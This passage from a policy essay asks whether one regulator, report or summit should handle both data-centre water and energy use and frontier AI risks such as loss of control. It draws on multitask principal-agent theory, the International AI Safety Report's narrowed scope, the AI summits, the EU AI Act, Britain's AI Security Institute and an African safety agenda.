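South Carolina offers the best case for an alliance. Annie Andrews, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's network spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million supporting Graham, who lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. A message about data centres may have helped to defeat a candidate whose backers oppose strict rules for AI models, although the national swing to the Democrats may have been enough on its own.

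In Ohio, Jon Husted led the Republican effort to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act in the Senate. The Democrat Sherrod Brown called him "the face of data centers" and beat him. Husted seems to have got little credit for dealing with data centres, let alone the credit for dealing with AI that Masley worries about, though his bill was far milder than a moratorium.

The groups that campaign trackers count as "pro-safety" may not remain allies. Gage points out that the label covers both Public First, which fears what advanced AI could do, and the two populist groups, which think the problem is who controls it. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, candidates may also refuse help from Public First, because Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind that network.

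The new Congress will also test the alliance. Hashim expects it to pass a law early in 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to divide over AI because those elected differ so much from one another. They also think voters will judge the party in 2028 by whether its AI policies have changed their daily lives. That would favour measures on electricity bills over model testing.

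## What one public body or summit can be asked to do

A law on testing frontier models would need an office to run the tests, and legislators might be tempted to put the same office in charge of data centres. The department proposed in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could easily expand to cover them too. Applied to institutions, premise (4) of the case for broad scope becomes the claim that one body would handle water use and loss of control better than two would, and premise (c) of the dilution objection becomes the claim that work on water would take staff and money from work on loss of control.

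### A regulator with two jobs

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of its examples is a school that pays teachers by test results. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss curiosity and creative thinking, so critics of such pay expect teachers to neglect whatever the tests leave out.

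In the simplest version of the model, a worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure the output of only one. The worker enjoys working up to a point, say 40 hours a week. If the employer pays only a fixed wage, the worker will divide those hours however the employer wants. If the employer adds even a small bonus for each unit of measured output, the worker spends every hour on the measured task, because the other earns nothing extra. So if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay only a fixed wage, even when the other task is easy to measure.

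Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that when an employer divides many tasks between two workers, no task should belong to both, and one worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other those that are easiest to measure. The employer can then offer strong rewards for the measurable work without drawing effort away from the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator has 100 weeks of staff time to divide between data centres' water use and the risk of losing control of a model. Inspectors can count the litres of water a data centre uses, but nobody can count the times a model would have escaped human control without the regulator's action. If *w* weeks on water are worth √*w* and *c* weeks on loss of control are worth 3√*c*, the best division is 10 weeks on water and 90 on loss of control.

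| Arrangement | Weeks on loss of control | Weeks on water | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator with a fixed budget | 90 | 10 | 31.6 |
| One regulator that earns extra money for each water inspection | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Two regulators, with extra money only for water inspections | 90 | 10, with 50% more done in each | 32.3 |

In the model, a single regulator with a fixed budget does almost as well as two. A single regulator loses most of its value only when legislators reward the work they can count. The model therefore supports premise (c) mainly for a combined body whose budget depends on visible results.

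Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this reasoning to American federal agencies. Congress cannot pay officials by results as a firm might, but it can cut an agency's budget, widen or narrow its powers and call its head to a hostile hearing. Biber concludes that agencies will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. The main example is the US Forest Service, which concentrated on timber long after Congress had told it to look after wildlife and recreation too. Biber acknowledges that parts of Congress may have wanted the agency to focus on timber. A future Congress might likewise welcome an AI regulator that concentrated on water, which voters ask about more often than loss of control.

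The shift would be slower than in the table, because hydrologists and model testers cannot quickly learn each other's jobs. It would happen through hiring, as the regulator filled vacancies with staff whose work pleased its budget committee. A separate safety office would also need something to show the committee. It could easily count the reports it had received or the models it had tested, whether or not the tests could have found anything.

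The Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it and gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This precedent is a stronger warning against asking one AI department to both promote and restrain the industry than against asking it to handle both water use and loss of control of AI. Promotion and safety conflict, while saving water and preventing loss of control mostly compete for staff.

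### What falls between two regulators

Some goals are too closely connected to assign to separate agencies. Biber points out that it would be silly to have different agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land, because each decision would affect the others. Water use and loss of control of AI are less closely connected, but both involve data centers. A water rule that applied only to large sites could spread computing across smaller sites that a safety regulator would struggle to find, as could a moratorium with a size threshold. A water regulator has no reason to take that effect into account.

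*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes how agencies that share a problem can blame each other for failures, and how companies can use one agency against another. Large banks reportedly did this around the 2008 financial crisis, when they approached sympathetic officials at one agency to counteract a tougher regulator at another. An AI company could tell a utility that a site needs 300 megawatts for intensive computing, and tell a safety regulator that the site will run only ordinary cloud services. Nobody would notice the contradiction without comparing the two statements.

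Separate agencies make it harder for a company to get its way, because it has to win over more of them. But if every agency has a veto, the company can block action by capturing just one.

Freeman and Rossi recommend that agencies coordinate instead of merging. When the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote joint rules for cars, they formed shared technical teams and pooled their data. The highway agency revised parts of its model using the environmental agency's research, but both kept their own models. Freeman and Rossi also want agencies to answer each other's comments publicly and in writing, because an agency can otherwise consult another and ignore what it hears. They want informal agreements between agencies to be more visible, since many are never published.

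The same approach would suit the register of large data centres described earlier. One body could run the register, while the water regulator kept its inspectors and the safety regulator kept its tests, with a legal duty to share conflicting figures.

Existing regulators also have advantages that a new AI office would lack. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions governed general-purpose AI partly through rules for particular fields, such as finance, health or elections. A financial regulator already has a list of the firms it supervises, a routine way to contact them and a mandate to prevent the harm in question. An expert interviewed for the study said that Chile's consumer agency issued a recommendation on AI transparency, which industry resisted at first, and that chatbots on commercial sites now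 identify themselves as AI. A water utility has similar advantages in dealing with a data centre. No existing regulator has a mandate to prevent loss of control, so a new body would add more in that area.

### Why the International AI Safety Report dropped the environment

Assessing evidence is a different job from regulating, and the most prominent assessment on AI, the International AI Safety Report, has tried both a narrow and a broad scope. Governments commissioned it after their first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The first full edition, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, was produced by 96 experts, including advisers nominated by 30 countries. It covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as well as jobs, bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The section on the environment was about 11 pages long, one page longer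 than the section on loss of control.

The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, dropped the sections on the environment, bias, privacy and copyright. It still covers the labour market and adds risks to human autonomy. It also mentions energy, but as a possible bottleneck on AI progress.

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired both editions, explained in a foreword that, after extensive consultation, the writers had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He argued that rigorous analysis is especially valuable there because so much is uncertain, and that a narrower report would complement broader ones, including that of a new United Nations panel.

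The choice roughly follows the capability criterion, which covers jobs lost to models but not a data centre's water use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, makes a similar distinction. It sorts the risks into five areas, with employment in one and catastrophe in another, but has none for the environment.

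Dropping subjects did not lengthen the section on loss of control. It went from about 10 pages to 8, while the whole chapter on risks fell from about 96 pages to 52. The page layouts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the cuts saved readers' time more than they shifted writers' effort to other subjects. Many of the dropped subjects had their own specialists. The first edition's writing group included Emma Strubell, known for early estimates of the energy that language models use. She would probably not have written about loss of control instead.

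International assessment still covers the environment because the United Nations took it up. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Marks & Clerk's *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (2026) names Bengio, who also leads the narrow assessment, as co-chair of this broader one with the journalist Maria Ressa.

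The panel's first findings cover seven subjects, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). The environment and security share one, and the economy has its own. Assessing the evidence on separate tracks caused a delay. The Safety Report stopped covering the environment in February, the panel released only a preliminary report in July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). A government that wanted an international assessment of AI's water use in the spring of 2026 had to rely on one from the previous year.

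### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Summits have less capacity than either kind of body, because they last a few days and leaders attend for only part of that time. There have been four since 2023, and their agendas have widened.

| Summit | Main subjects | Result for frontier safety | Who declined to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | risks from frontier models | a declaration on catastrophic harm, and the Safety Report | no major power that attended |
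| Seoul, May 2024 | safety, innovation and inclusion | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks | China (ministers' statement) |
| Paris, February 2025 | public-interest AI, work, culture, trust and governance, with sustainability throughout | a sentence noting the earlier commitments | United States and United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | access to AI, skills, development, efficient use of resources, safety | voluntary company promises on usage data and tests in more languages | no major power that attended |

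The Bletchley summit was deliberately narrow, but 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. In an open letter, more than 100 trade unions, charities and experts called the summit a "missed opportunity" and complained that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

Fifteen months later, the French hosts added most of what the letter's signatories had wanted. Governments and companies at the Paris summit started a coalition on sustainable AI, and the hosts promoted research on AI's energy use and its effects on work. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called this summit a "missed opportunity", but he wanted more urgency about the risks of advanced AI.

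Britain and the United States declined to sign for different reasons. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Only the British objection fits the claim that a wide agenda had pushed out the most serious risks.

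The Seoul summit is the best evidence that a wider agenda need not weaken safety commitments. Its hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and companies still made their most specific safety promises there. Those promises also lasted after the Paris summit shifted its focus. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

Government priorities changed more between the Seoul and Paris summits than the summits' scope did. President Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit and had already revoked Biden's order on AI. France used the event to announce over €100 billion of investment in AI. Weeks earlier, the French and British ministers for AI had written in a foreword to the first Safety Report that "there will be no adoption of this technology without safety".

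The New Delhi summit had the broadest agenda of all, and the United States endorsed its declaration. But Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said there that his government rejected global governance of AI. Days earlier, it had voted against the UN panel. The declaration was easy to sign because it was not binding, but the United States evidently objected to international bodies that might constrain it, whatever their scope.

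Breadth probably had a smaller effect. A host with five themes can announce success on four and do nothing about the fifth, which was much harder at Bletchley, where there was only one theme. A summit's agenda is also short enough for subjects to displace each other, so premise (c) is more plausible for summits than for public opinion. Governments that wanted to drop frontier safety could use the other subjects as cover, but the cases suggest they had already decided to drop it.

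In a transcript published by the United Nations, a speaker thanking member states for the new panel said that, unlike a summit, it has "a mandate, a timeline, and accountability to evidence". That distinction seems right, because a standing body can give each subject its own staff and return to it every year, while a subject left out of a summit may have to wait until the next host sets the agenda.

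### Energy and systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers both the energy use of models and catastrophic risk, and the European AI Office supervises both. All providers of general-purpose models must keep records of their models' energy use. If a model poses *systemic risk*, its provider must also test it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

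The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A data centre's water use could therefore hardly count. In July 2025 independent experts finished a Code of Practice for the European Commission, which companies can sign to show that they comply. It makes four systemic risks mandatory for every signatory that provides such a model to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
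- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The Code also lists examples that companies should draw on when they look for other systemic risks, including risks to the environment, economic security, privacy and democracy. Each company decides whether any of these is systemic for its model. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested against a draft of the Code that made assessing some risks to rights and democracy optional.

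Energy reporting takes little time away from work on the four mandatory risks, because a company fills in a few lines of a form and the AI Office can file them. It also does little for a town near a data centre, because the form covers the energy used by a model, which may have been trained in another country, and leaves out water. A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy and water use. The EU therefore covers energy in the same AI law as the four risks, but leaves local effects to energy law.

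The Code has three chapters, which companies can sign separately. xAI, whose turbines caused the dispute in Memphis, signed only the safety and security chapter. The energy form is in the transparency chapter, so xAI still has to meet the Act's energy requirement in some other way. Its choice shows that a company may accept only part of a broad policy when it can.

EU legislators also treated frontier safety separately from rules about work. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, including software that employers use to hire or dismiss people, from August 2026 to December 2027. It kept the duties on general-purpose models in place, and the Commission gained the power to fine their providers in August 2026. As in California, the rules for frontier models went ahead while rules about work did not, at least for now. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European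 firms and depend on technical standards that were not ready, so the delay is weak evidence that frontier safety held them back, but it is hard to reconcile with the dilution objection.

The bigger threat to enforcement is the division of work between regulators. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Office supervises models while national authorities supervise many of the systems built on them, and that AI agents make it harder to tell who is responsible. It also warns that oversight needs costly technical expertise, which governments struggle to provide. The changes agreed in 2026 would give the AI Office supervision of some systems when the same company makes both the model and the system.

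### A change of name in London

Britain created its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit to test frontier models and study their risks. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the interior ministry to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

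The institute had never been responsible for water or electricity, so the change is not direct evidence about how policy should treat them. Ministers removed bias from the institute's work and added another present harm, so they did not simply concentrate it on catastrophe. Political priorities explain that exchange better than a shortage of staff does, since Britain was courting American investment and a new American government that disliked talk of bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, criticised the loss of the work on bias.

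The institute's remit still covered the risk of losing control of AI. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Müller and Spielkamp cite the project as a sign that fear of superintelligence attracts money that accountability for present harms does not.

The institute also supplies the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. The UK government (2025) promised to keep supplying it until governments agree on a permanent international home. The institute's remit narrowed a year before the Report's did, and both dropped bias as a topic. But the Report's writers had full discretion over its content, and their published reasons for the change do not mention the institute, so the timing may be a coincidence.

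### The African case for a wider agenda

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) describe AI safety as covering threats to both people and the environment, and object to how a few rich countries have defined it. The risks they list for Africa include job losses, election interference, dependence on foreign companies, a shortage of computing power and environmental damage made worse by climate change. They worry that global rules will leave out social and economic effects because influential governments focus on technical questions, and that regions such as Africa will suffer most as a result.

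They built their list on the categories in the first International AI Safety Report, which they call the gold standard in the field. The second edition then dropped several of the subjects they rely on, including the environment. This is a drawback of narrowing an international report, because a country with its own research institutes can study the dropped subjects itself, but many others have no substitute for the report. Only three of the 30 countries that nominated advisers to the first edition were African: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

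The case also rests on limited capacity. Only 26.8% of the African states the paper analysed showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and none had a dedicated safety institute. A government that can afford only one such body cannot follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate the tasks. Capacity is short elsewhere too. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

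A small institute with a wide remit risks doing every job badly, like the regulator with ten staff described earlier. It could reduce this risk by skipping work that others have already done. A test of whether a model helps to make a pathogen gives much the same result in Accra as in London, but a test in English may miss failures in Twi or Swahili. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. Nobody else is likely to provide those tests.

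An institute that specialised in this way would depend on foreign governments for evidence about catastrophic risk. Those governments may keep their results secret or change what they study, as Britain and the United States have done. Segun and colleagues want African control over technology partly to avoid such dependence. They also propose a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, where member states could jointly demand the results from foreign governments.
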